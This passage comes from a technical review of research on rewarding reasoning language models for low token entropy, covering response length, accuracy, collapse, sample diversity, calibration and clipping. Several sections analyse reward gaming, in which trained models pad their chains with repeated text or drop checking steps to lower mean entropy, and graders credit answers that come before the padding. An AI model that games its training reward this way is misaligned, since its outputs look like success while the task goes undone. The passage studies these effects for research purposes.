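L₀ and A₀ are the untrained model's average length and accuracy, 8,474 tokens and 58.1%. Uniform minimisation scores 1.06, the sum of a length term of 0.69 and an accuracy term of 5 × 0.074 = 0.37. The Entropy Trend Reward scores 1.53, with a length term of 0.68 and an accuracy term of 5 × 0.17 = 0.85.

The length terms are nearly identical, so the ranking depends on accuracy. About 0.45 of the 0.47 difference in score comes from the seven extra problems solved on AMC23 and AIME24, so the score is no more certain than those seven results.

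With the factor of five, one percentage point of average accuracy counts as much as shortening responses by 8.6% of their original length. The size of the factor doesn't affect which of these two rewards scores higher unless it is far below 1, but it does affect how uniform minimisation compares with gentler methods. Xiong and colleagues also trained the 7B model with Huang and colleagues' reward, which penalises entropy in the chain of thought and rewards it in the final answer. That model averaged about 70% accuracy with 5,100 tokens.

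| Reward | Factor of 1 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mean entropy | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| Entropy Trend Reward | 0.85 | 1.53 | 2.38 |
| Low entropy in the chain, credit in the answer | 0.60 | 1.41 | 2.42 |

At a factor of 1, uniform minimisation beats Huang and colleagues' reward because it saves much more text. At 5, uniform minimisation comes last, and at 10, Huang and colleagues' reward comes first. The right factor depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than a slow one, which benchmarks can't determine.

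The score depends even more on the baseline. On the three tests that both papers cover, uniform minimisation scores 1.26 against the greedy baseline and 0.02 against the sampled one, while the Entropy Trend Reward scores 1.74 and 0.40. Part of the difference comes from mixing decoding methods, but a low baseline also inflates the score because the gain in accuracy is larger and is divided by a smaller number.

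### Accuracy with and without an entropy term

Huang and colleagues trained three models both with and without their entropy term, which provides a control that the main comparison lacks. The table shows the total number of correct answers from all three models.

| Test | Correctness only | With entropy term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3,668 of 3,957 | 3,647 of 3,957 | −21 |
| MATH500 | 1,234 of 1,500 | 1,233 of 1,500 | −1 |
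| AMC23 | 99 of 120 | 100 of 120 | +1 |
| AIME24 | 49 of 90 | 42 of 90 | −7 |

The entropy term made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH500 and AMC23, although it cut response length sharply. On AIME24, the hardest of the four tests, the 1.5B model solved three fewer problems with the term, and the other two models each solved two fewer. Uniform minimisation also trailed the Entropy Trend Reward by the most on AIME24.

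The AIME24 loss is about one standard error, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The GSM8K loss, most of which came from Qwen3-8B, is also within the noise. But the agreement across three models and two research teams makes it more likely that lowering entropy reduces accuracy on the hardest problems. Such a loss might well not show up on easy tests, because a model that solves a problem at the first attempt doesn't need to reconsider.

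### Entropy in the final answer

Huang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that their reward gives credit for entropy in the final answer. For a right answer, the reward falls by this penalty:

max(0, H̄ of the chain − α · H̄ of the answer)

The first term is the mean entropy over the chain of thought, the second is the mean entropy over the final answer, and α controls how the answer's entropy affects the penalty. Suppose the two means are 0.30 and 0.10 nats. At α = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the penalty is 0.20. At α = 0, the answer's entropy doesn't count, and the penalty is 0.30. At α = −1, entropy in both the chain of thought and the answer is penalised, for a total of 0.40.

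They trained Qwen3-4B at several values of α and averaged its accuracy over the same four tests. At α = 1 it scored 80.5%, close to the untrained model's 81.1%. Accuracy was lower at α = 0 and lower still at α = −1, where the responses were also shorter. At high values of α the model behaved much like the untrained one and wrote longer responses, as expected from the formula, because a large credit reduces the penalty to zero.

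Huang and colleagues conclude that a model needs some flexibility in its final answer to adjust its conclusions. They describe the alternative as reward gaming, in which the model lowers entropy indiscriminately. The experiment is consistent with that account, but lowering α from 1 to −1 extends the penalty to the answer and also doubles the penalty's size in the example above, so the loss of accuracy could come from stronger pressure overall. A run at α = 0 with a smaller weight on the whole penalty would help separate the two explanations.

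The setting α = −1 is close to uniform minimisation, but it adds one average for the chain and one for the answer, so the two count equally whatever their lengths. If the chain has 3,000 tokens and the answer has 500, each answer token has six times the weight of a chain token. Uniform minimisation would weight all 3,500 tokens equally, giving the answer much less influence.

The 7B results agree with the α test, since the model trained on Huang and colleagues' reward reached about 70% accuracy and the one trained with uniform minimisation reached 62.5%. But Xiong and colleagues trained the first model with a tenth of their default learning rate, and its responses remained almost twice as long. It may have kept its accuracy because the training changed it less, rather than because of the credit for uncertain answers.

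## Low entropy as the only reward: early gains, repetition and collapse

A reward based only on low entropy needs no answer key. In May 2025 three teams trained models only to lower their entropy and reported large gains on maths and science tests. Other teams then trained for longer and found that the gains usually reverse. Accuracy falls, and the responses either shrink to a fraction of their former length or fill with repetition until they reach the token limit.

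### The results of May 2025

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba maths model that had no instruction training, on 35,000 problems with the answers removed. They rewarded the model for keeping the sum of its token entropies low. The table shows average accuracy over five maths tests and includes runs that did use the answers. RLOO is a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others.

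| Training | Uses answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% |
| Direct entropy loss | No | 40.2% |
| Reward for the majority answer | No | 40.7% |
| Reward for low entropy | No | 42.9% |
| GRPO, reward for correctness | Yes | 42.1% |
| RLOO, reward for correctness | Yes | 43.9% |

The entropy reward did about as well as a reward based on the answer key. However, Agarwal and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning runs early based on validation results, so the table wouldn't show any later decline.

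Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded low mean entropy in six instruction-tuned models. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained the most on AIME24, rising from 11.0% to 27.0%, and it rose from 31.1% to 36.5% on GPQA. On GSM8K, where the training and test questions differed, one weak model gained 11 points and the other five gained about one point or less. Most of those five had little room to improve, so their small gains don't show that the method works only on questions the model has trained on.

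Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the direct loss on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. After ten steps, its accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six maths, logic and coding tests from 29.2% to 51.1%. But they needed the answer to choose this problem, because they picked one that the model solved only some of the time. Average scores could also differ by a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings, and the published comparison across models uses peak performance.

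### Why accuracy rises at first

All three teams offer roughly the same explanation. A capable model is right more often when it is confident, so making its favoured responses more probable raises accuracy without teaching it anything new. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, put this into mathematics. Suppose training maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the reward for each response stays fixed, the best possible model gives response y the probability:

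π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a reward of 1 for giving the model's most common answer and 0 for any other. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and β is 1, its probability rises to 0.80 at the optimum. Using the result as the new reference gives 0.92, and another round gives 0.97. He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable.

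The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 would follow the same path. With an entropy reward, r is −H̄, so the responses with the most predictable text get the highest reward, and these need not contain the most common answer.

He and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, rewarding a high average log-probability of the text it wrote. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

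Sharpening existing preferences probably doesn't account for all of the early gains, though. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.2% on the five tests Agarwal and colleagues used, slightly more than the untuned model scored after entropy training. Sharpening the instruction-tuned model's distributions as it answered raised its score only to 46.4%. Much of the untuned model's 18-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish and present an answer, which instruction tuning also teaches.

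As a control, Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded models only for formatting their answers correctly. The entropy reward did better than this format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test, and was never more than 0.7 points behind. They also tried random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average over five tests was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either the format reward or random rewards, and 57.7% with the entropy reward. Random rewards, which had no connection with confidence or correctness, therefore produced about a third of the gain seen with the entropy reward.

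Training a model to raise entropy can also produce an early gain. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an experiment in which a term that raises entropy, with no reward for right answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that such training eventually collapses, but its early gain resembles the one they got by lowering entropy. An early gain in a Qwen maths model is therefore poor evidence that lower entropy caused it.

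Qwen models might also have seen the test problems during their original training. A later version of the one-problem work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this with a seven-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data cleared of test problems. The model still improved substantially in maths, logic and coding. Contamination is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, but a new model can also gain from better formatting.

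The results depend heavily on the starting model. With the entropy reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over the five maths tests rose from 19.6% to 19.9%, while training with the answers raised it to 25.6%. Agarwal and colleagues also found almost no improvement on predicting a particular person's values, a task where a confident model is not especially likely to be right. When Gao and colleagues applied their loss to a model that had already had reinforcement learning for correct answers, its average fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. That model is the closest of these to a reasoning model, although Gao and colleagues used a direct loss on one problem.

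### What happens after the first few dozen steps

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy as they trained several Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems. They used eight rollouts per problem, a KL weight of 0.005 and negative mean entropy as one of the rewards. The table shows accuracy in those runs.

| Model | Test | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
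| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 52.4% | 54.0% | Collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 52.4% | Collapsed | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500 | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 30.8% | 15.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 61.5% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 30.8% |

After 80 steps, Qwen3-4B's score had risen by almost 20 points on MATH500 and fallen by almost 20 on AIME. The token limits are a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens on MATH500, which cut off many of the Qwen3 models' long chains, and 20,480 on AIME. Shorter reasoning would let more MATH500 answers finish within the limit. Far fewer AIME answers would have been cut off to begin with, so the loss of checking would show more clearly there. But the AIME percentages fit a set of only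 26 problems, so Qwen3-4B's decline is from 13 correct answers to 8, or about 1.4 standard errors.

One published sample shows both effects. The task was to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, then used up its remaining tokens on whether to write it as 3 − 13x. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it solved the problem directly. After 80 steps, it simplified the polynomial correctly but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x, and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Substituting x = 1 would have exposed the error, because the polynomial equals −10 there and the answer gives −2.

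Zhang and colleagues also looked at what caused the early improvement when the reward was self-certainty, a related measure of how far the model's distributions are from uniform. Qwen2.5-3B's scored accuracy on MATH500 rose over the first 20 steps because it put more answers in the required box. Ignoring format, it had 291 right answers before training and 289 at step 20. The text of *No Free Lunch* gives 235 for step 40, but the detailed counts add up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers appear to have been swapped. By either count, the model was worse at the maths itself by step 40 than before training.

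Words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe" became rarer in the self-certainty runs. Zhang and colleagues tracked 14 of these "transitional words", and their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in 80 steps. This drop in frequency is better evidence that the model was checking less than a drop in the raw count would be. They argue that using fewer of these words first corrects the model's underconfidence and then makes it overconfident. That can't be the only cause of the decline in accuracy, because Qwen2.5-3B used these words at a frequency of only 0.007 to begin with, and its accuracy still fell by 13 points between steps 20 and 80.

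When a run collapsed outright, the training updates became extremely large and response length dropped suddenly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to only some combinations of reward and model.

### Why predictable padding pays

This kind of training can also fail by making chains longer and repetitive. The 2,500-token chain in the earlier example had a total entropy of 800 nats, or a mean of 0.32 nats per token. Suppose the model adds 1,000 tokens that repeat what it has already written, at 0.05 nats each. The total rises to 850 nats, but the mean falls to 850/3,500, or about 0.24.

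| Repeated tokens added | Total length | Total entropy (nats) | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 800 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 850 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 4,500 | 900 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 1,050 | 0.14 |

Removing all five checking episodes from the same chain also brought the mean down to 0.20 nats per token, so a model earns the same reward for cutting 1,500 tokens of checking as for keeping them and adding 2,000 tokens of repetition. Cutting stops helping once only the derivation is left, but further repetition can bring the mean as close to 0.05 as the token limit allows, or even lower if the model grows more certain as it repeats itself.

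A reward based on total entropy has the opposite bias. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas sum entropy over tokens. Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues and a later team studying code all averaged it instead, even where they credit the reward to Agarwal and colleagues, so their repetitive runs do not directly test the original reward.

He et al. compared rewards based on the probability of the whole response with rewards averaged over its tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems under similar conditions, tuning the settings separately for each reward. Responses became too short when the reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities and so falls with every token added. When rewarded for low mean token entropy or high average log-probability, the model padded its responses with repeated text. All these rewards favour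 confidence, so the difference is most likely due to how they treat length.

In theory, a small KL penalty does little to prevent padding. In the example, 1,000 repeated tokens increase the reward by 0.077. With β = 0.005, He and colleagues' formula multiplies the relative probability of the padded response by exp(0.077/0.005), or about five million. If the reference model padded its text only once for every million normal endings, padded responses would still be more common at the optimum.

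Real training may never get there, because it can reinforce only what the model samples, and the model may never repeat itself in a rollout. But repetition could become more likely as entropy falls. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models loop more at low temperatures, and lower entropy makes sampling at a fixed temperature behave more like low-temperature sampling. Responses could therefore get shorter first and repetitive later, though this is an inference from the two findings, and neither team tested it.

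### Short responses, then full-length ones

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains some evidence for that order. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, limiting responses to 8,192 tokens. They compared four confidence rewards with GRPO that used test cases to check each program. By step 100, average response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the confidence rewards, and to about 5,300 with test cases. The confidence-trained models used far fewer reasoning words, repeated themselves more, and became more confident in both correct and incorrect programs.

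The next table gives the approximate final length, in tokens, under different training settings. It covers mean token entropy and two of the other rewards, which are the average log-probability of the text the model wrote and the average gap in probability between its top two choices. The default settings were 16 rollouts, no KL penalty and one pass over each batch.

| Setting | Token entropy | Log-probability | Top-two gap |
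|---|---|---|---|
| Default, after 150 to 170 steps | 8,100 | 8,000 | 8,180 |
| 12 rollouts | Under 1,400 | 1,080 | 950 |
| 8 rollouts | Under 1,400 | 1,340 | 1,380 |
| KL weight of 0.005 | 1,038 | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Three passes over each batch | 8,174 | 1,340 | 8,150 |

The worst token-entropy run made three passes over each batch. Its accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%, with responses averaging 8,174 tokens. By then the average negative log-probability of the tokens it wrote was about 0.007 nats, corresponding to a probability of about 99.3% per token. The extra passes were not harmful in themselves, since three passes with test cases and a different clipping limit gave the best final accuracy in that comparison, 17.7%.

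Jin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the training signal determines whether responses become short or long, and that the KL penalty changes the collapse from long responses to short ones. Training time may be a simpler explanation. Under the default settings, responses are short at step 100 in the main results but nearly full-length 50 to 70 steps later in the table. These appear to be the same runs, because accuracy peaks at the same value and around the same step in both (16.6% near step 30 for token entropy, and 15.1% near step 50 for log-probability). If so, the model first cut its reasoning to about 1,000 tokens and then made its responses longer again by repeating itself.

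The runs with fewer rollouts may have ended before the second stage. For self-certainty, the fourth reward, Jin and colleagues trained with 12 rollouts for only 70 steps and with 8 rollouts for only 80, and they report the KL run at step 80. The runs in the table may have had similar lengths. Three passes per batch mean more updates per step, which would make repetition start earlier, as happened with two of the three rewards. Self-certainty is an exception, since its responses were still short after 200 steps. Continuing the KL runs to step 160 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

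Despite its repetition, the default token-entropy run still solved 13.9% of problems at step 160, compared with about 13% for the short-response runs with fewer rollouts. Its responses averaged 8,100 tokens, so nearly all of them must have come close to the limit. The model probably wrote a complete program before padding the response, which would have let the grader find the program.

The short-response stage is also largely reversible, at least for this reward. Jin and colleagues took the token-entropy model from step 105 and trained it for 40 more steps with test cases. Its accuracy reached 14.8%, close to the 15.4% reached by training with test cases throughout.

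### What favours shortening and what favours repetition

The correctness gate should discourage repetition, although none of these experiments isolates its effect on length. A response that loops until the length limit without giving an answer gets a reward of −1 with the gate, but one of the highest rewards in its group without it. The gated run by Xiong and colleagues fits this expectation, since it shortened responses without lowering average accuracy. However, repetition can still increase the reward if the grader accepts an answer that appears before the padding, as it probably did in the code study. On easy questions where every rollout is right, GRPO's normalisation would strongly reinforce that repetition.

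A model that begins with long chains of thought has many uncertain checks to drop, so shortening them is probably the easiest way to lower its entropy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did shorten its chains first. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no reasoning training and has few such checks, ended in repetition. But Qwen2.5-3B also has few of them, and it collapsed with a sudden fall in length, so the starting model alone doesn't determine how length changes.

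The KL penalty slows the process at best. All the runs that Jin and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.005 ended with short responses, and Zhang and colleagues used the same weight in the runs that collapsed. He and colleagues varied the KL penalty, batch size, temperature and number of rollouts across five rewards that need no reference answers, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. Their most stable configuration, which rewarded the majority answer, lasted about 1,000 steps.

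The number of different training problems matters too. With the majority-answer reward, He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it on 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise a few problems without changing much elsewhere. This could help explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues, who trained on as few as 30 questions at a time, reported lasting gains. Training on a small set can still fail under some forms of entropy minimisation. Gao and colleagues trained on one problem and saw average accuracy fall after about ten steps. They used a direct loss and a learning rate 20 times that of Prabhudesai and colleagues, so their model may have gone through the same stages much faster.

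## Loss of variety across samples during training

A reasoning model can explore by trying several routes within one chain of thought, or by producing different chains when it answers the same question several times. It can do one without the other. For example, five short chains may each commit to a different method without reconsidering it, or five long chains may all try the same three methods in the same order. A reward for low mean entropy discourages both kinds of exploration, because both need points where more than one continuation is plausible. Losing checks within a chain affects the answer at hand, but losing variety across samples also limits what further training can find.

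### How low entropy weakens the training signal

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. Suppose the model solves a hard problem only if it takes the less likely option, which has a probability of 0.3, at each of three forks. A rollout then succeeds 2.7% of the time, and a group of 16 contains at least one success about 35% of the time. If training lowers each of those probabilities to 0.1, the entropy at each fork falls from 0.61 to 0.33 nats. A rollout then succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a group contains at least one success only 1.6% of the time.

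When one of 16 rollouts is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. When none is right, the model learns nothing from that group. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, describe how the rollouts in a group grow alike as entropy falls, which makes comparing them less informative. They also derive a feedback loop. Reinforcing an improbable token raises entropy, but a low-entropy model rarely samples such tokens, so it gets fewer updates that could raise its entropy again. This fits Cheng and colleagues' observation that rare solutions tend to appear when entropy is high.

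Entropy usually falls even when nothing in the reward refers to it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why with an approximation for the change in entropy at one position after a small training step:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls when the more probable tokens also have the higher advantages. For example, if the next token is either "so", with probability 0.6 and advantage +1, or "wait", with probability 0.4 and advantage −1.5, the covariance is about +0.24 and entropy falls. With the signs of the advantages swapped, entropy rises at the same rate. In the paper's training runs, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier questions.

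When only correctness is rewarded, the covariance is positive only to the extent that the model's preferred answers are right. A reward for low mean entropy makes it positive by design, because the most predictable rollouts get the highest advantages. This happens even when every rollout in a group is right and correctness alone would provide no signal. Such groups can be common. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model under a length limit, nearly 40% of the questions in each batch eventually had all 16 rollouts right. In theory, uniform entropy minimisation should speed up the decline that ordinary training already causes.

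### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They rewarded correct answers and used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy term. Entropy dropped sharply towards zero while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 update steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The two quantities followed this formula closely:

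R = −a·e^H + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is mean entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The effective number of options per token is e^H. Accuracy rises linearly as e^H falls, reaching its ceiling of b − a at zero entropy, where e^H equals 1.

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, for example, accuracy is 31% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 47% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats can gain only about three more percentage points, however long it continues. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. They found the same curve with different reinforcement learning algorithms.

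The formula describes runs in which entropy fell as a by-product of learning to give correct answers. So although it gives the highest accuracy at zero entropy, it doesn't predict what happens when training pushes entropy down directly. In the code experiments of Jin, Zhao and colleagues, an entropy reward made a model almost certain of every token while its accuracy fell to 8.3%. A smooth fit is also weak evidence of causation, because two quantities that change quickly and then level off often trace a simple curve when plotted against each other.

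The ceiling applies only if nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues designed two methods that restrain updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software they used, the better method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8% with GRPO to 52.2%. The 7B model gained only 2.0 points.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. The model ended at 0.31 nats with an average maths accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 0.018 nats and 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues say that the relation they found between entropy and accuracy may not be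 universal, because studies with other models or with training text from other sources found different patterns. The best-supported finding is that ordinary training tends to use up entropy early, and that progress slows at about the same time.

### Diversity and pass@k

No published work appears to measure pass@k for uniform entropy minimisation with a correctness gate. Xiong and colleagues took one greedy answer per problem, which can't show whether repeated samples would differ. The argument that this training loses solutions across samples therefore relies on related methods. Testing it directly would require sampling many answers per problem from a model trained this way and from a control trained on correctness alone.

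Jin, Gao and colleagues ran the closest experiment to training directly for lower entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a correctness reward, and added an entropy term to the loss with a coefficient of 0.002, 0.001, 0 or −0.001. The negative coefficient minimises entropy on both right and wrong answers, and it worsened the collapse in entropy compared with ordinary GRPO. They measured variety by how many of the short token sequences in the model's answers to AIME 2024 problems were distinct. Variety followed entropy closely during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across the four runs. This shows that the loss of token entropy also reduces variety in the finished text, although less repetition within each answer could also raise the measure.

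Their main results omit pass@64 for the entropy-minimising run but report it for 19 other variants of the training. The table groups those variants by final entropy and averages the scores in each group. The maths columns cover five tests, and the last column covers one coding test and one instruction-following test.

| Final entropy (nats) | Variants | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@64 | Code and instructions, pass@64 |
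|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.02 | 4 | 44.2% | 69.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 | 44.4% | 72.0% | 51.8% |
| Over 0.1 | 10 | 44.2% | 73.6% | 49.9% |

Pass@1 on maths was nearly the same in all three groups, but pass@64 was about four points lower in the group with the least entropy. Every variant above 0.1 nats had a higher pass@64 than every variant below 0.02. The untrained model scored 20.4% at pass@1 and 68.4% at pass@64, so the low-entropy variants more than doubled their accuracy on a single answer but hardly increased the share of problems they could solve in 64 attempts. This loss would not be visible in pass@1 alone. The pattern did not hold outside maths, where the high-entropy group did slightly worse.

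These groups differ in more than entropy. Also, the entropy figures come from the end of training, while the scores come from the saved version of the model that did best on AIME 2025.

A cleaner comparison changes only the number of updates per batch. Raising it from one to four lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats and average maths pass@64 from 74.4% to 71.3%. On MATH500, pass@64 fell from 96.8% to 90.8%, a loss of 30 problems, which is too many for chance to explain. Pass@1 also fell there, from 78.1% to 72.1%. Jin, Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting, which could reduce both entropy and pass@64 without either causing the other.

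There is weaker evidence that training for short answers reduces variety. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the length penalty of Arora and Zanette and drew 16 answers per question. Pass@16 stayed the same on three of six tests, fell by 0.2 points on GSM8K and MATH500, and fell by a single problem on AIME24. These results barely support their claim that the penalty "consistently degrades" pass@k. The penalty also shortened AIME24 responses by only 8%, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong compression.

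Luo, Liu and colleagues also found that a heavier length penalty lowered entropy. *DeepCompress* (2025) reports low entropy under a length penalty, and higher entropy and improved maths scores under a length bonus. Training a model to reason more briefly may therefore come with a loss of variety, whether or not the reward includes entropy.

One advantage of shorter answers is that more samples fit into the same time. The shortened 7B model of Liu and colleagues gained 27% in accuracy on AIME24 over the original when both generated answers in parallel for the same length of time. Because the comparison fixes time rather than the number of samples, it doesn't show whether each extra sample adds less than it did before shortening.

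### Confidence in wrong answers

A well-calibrated model is more confident when it is right. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested calibration by comparing the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses. GRPO made it more confident in both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were stronger in the entropy-minimising run and weaker in the two runs with an entropy bonus.

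This is a problem for entropy minimisation, because its early gains depend on confident answers being right more often. As the gap narrows, confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness, both for training and for anyone deciding which answers to trust. The loss term in this experiment also made the model more certain of wrong answers, so a correctness gate might limit the damage. But the gate acts only on rollouts sampled in training, and the greater certainty could still carry over to questions the model later gets wrong.

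### Compression against accuracy training

Training a model to give shorter answers and find new solutions at the same time could stall if shortening lowers entropy and finding new solutions requires entropy. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this the "entropy conflict" in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill models to give shorter answers to questions the models got right at least half the time and to improve accuracy on the rest. Response length hardly fell after the first 400 steps, even when training continued for another 400.

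They trace the conflict between accuracy training and compression training to connective words such as "then", "therefore" and "alternatively". Many of these are high-entropy tokens, which receive larger updates than near-certain ones. When a long chain ends in a right answer, accuracy training reinforces its connectives, so the model writes them more often, and each one tends to start another step. Compression training treats the same words as redundant and lowers their probability.

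Uniform entropy minimisation with GRPO should unintentionally produce a similar conflict, because it discourages uncertain connectives mainly on questions the model always gets right, and on other questions it reinforces whatever led to right answers.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the conflict by training first for compression and then for accuracy, with a higher sampling temperature in the second stage. The table shows how the order affects the 1.5B model, with average response length in brackets.

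| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% (5,485) | 84.6% (1,909) |
| Compression, then accuracy | 87.4% (1,180) | 87.2% (586) |
| Accuracy, then compression | 83.6% (1,089) | 80.9% (460) |

Ending with compression rather than accuracy training gives similar lengths but lowers the GSM8K score by 6.3 points, or more than 80 questions. Accuracy training can evidently follow compression without undoing most of the shortening. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, since a final stage of accuracy training might help for other reasons.

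The claim that accuracy training raises entropy is also hard to reconcile with the runs of Cui and colleagues, in which entropy fell under a reward for correctness alone. The starting models may explain the disagreement. Cui and colleagues began with base models, whereas Zhu and colleagues began with models that already reasoned at length, and started accuracy training after compression had lowered entropy. Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that requiring brevity as well as accuracy can't increase the entropy of the output. However, conditioning lowers entropy only on average, and a particular condition can raise it, so the proof doesn't guarantee that compression will lower entropy in a given run.

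### Clipping under a length limit

Part of the collapse comes from GRPO's clipping rule. Within one batch, the rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. A token that starts at 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because its probability would have to exceed 1. The rule therefore holds back unlikely tokens far more than likely ones.

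Liu and colleagues looked at which tokens hit this upper limit when they trained DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model to answer within a length limit. Only about 1% of tokens did, but many of them were words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "thus". The clipped tokens had lower probabilities and higher entropy than the rest. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per response and a higher clipping threshold, entropy dropped at first and then rose again instead of collapsing. Their full method recovered the accuracy lost to shortening, but it also included a new way of selecting questions, so the recovery can't be attributed to the clipping change alone.

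Jin, Gao and colleagues also found that raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% kept entropy higher, leaving the model at 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. Their results suggest a benefit across samples too. Average maths pass@64 was 73.8% with the higher limit, compared with 71.3% with the lower one, though pass@1 was a point lower.

Raising the upper threshold would probably do less to protect these words under uniform entropy minimisation. A higher threshold lets training reinforce "wait" more strongly when a rollout containing it has a positive advantage. But when every answer in a group is right, the entropy reward tends to give such rollouts a negative advantage, and the upper threshold doesn't limit how far training then lowers the probability of "wait".

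### Does falling entropy cause the harm?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that entropy doesn't determine performance in either direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of correctness. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH500 often improved in the runs without clipping and sometimes declined in those with it, although some runs improved as entropy fell.

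Random rewards can change a model's entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues analyse a simple case with two possible tokens, where a random update is equally likely to favour either. If the leading token has a probability below about 0.82, an update in its favour lowers entropy by more than an equal update against it raises entropy, so entropy falls on average. Above that threshold, entropy rises on average. A model that is already nearly certain at most positions can therefore become less certain under random, unclipped training.

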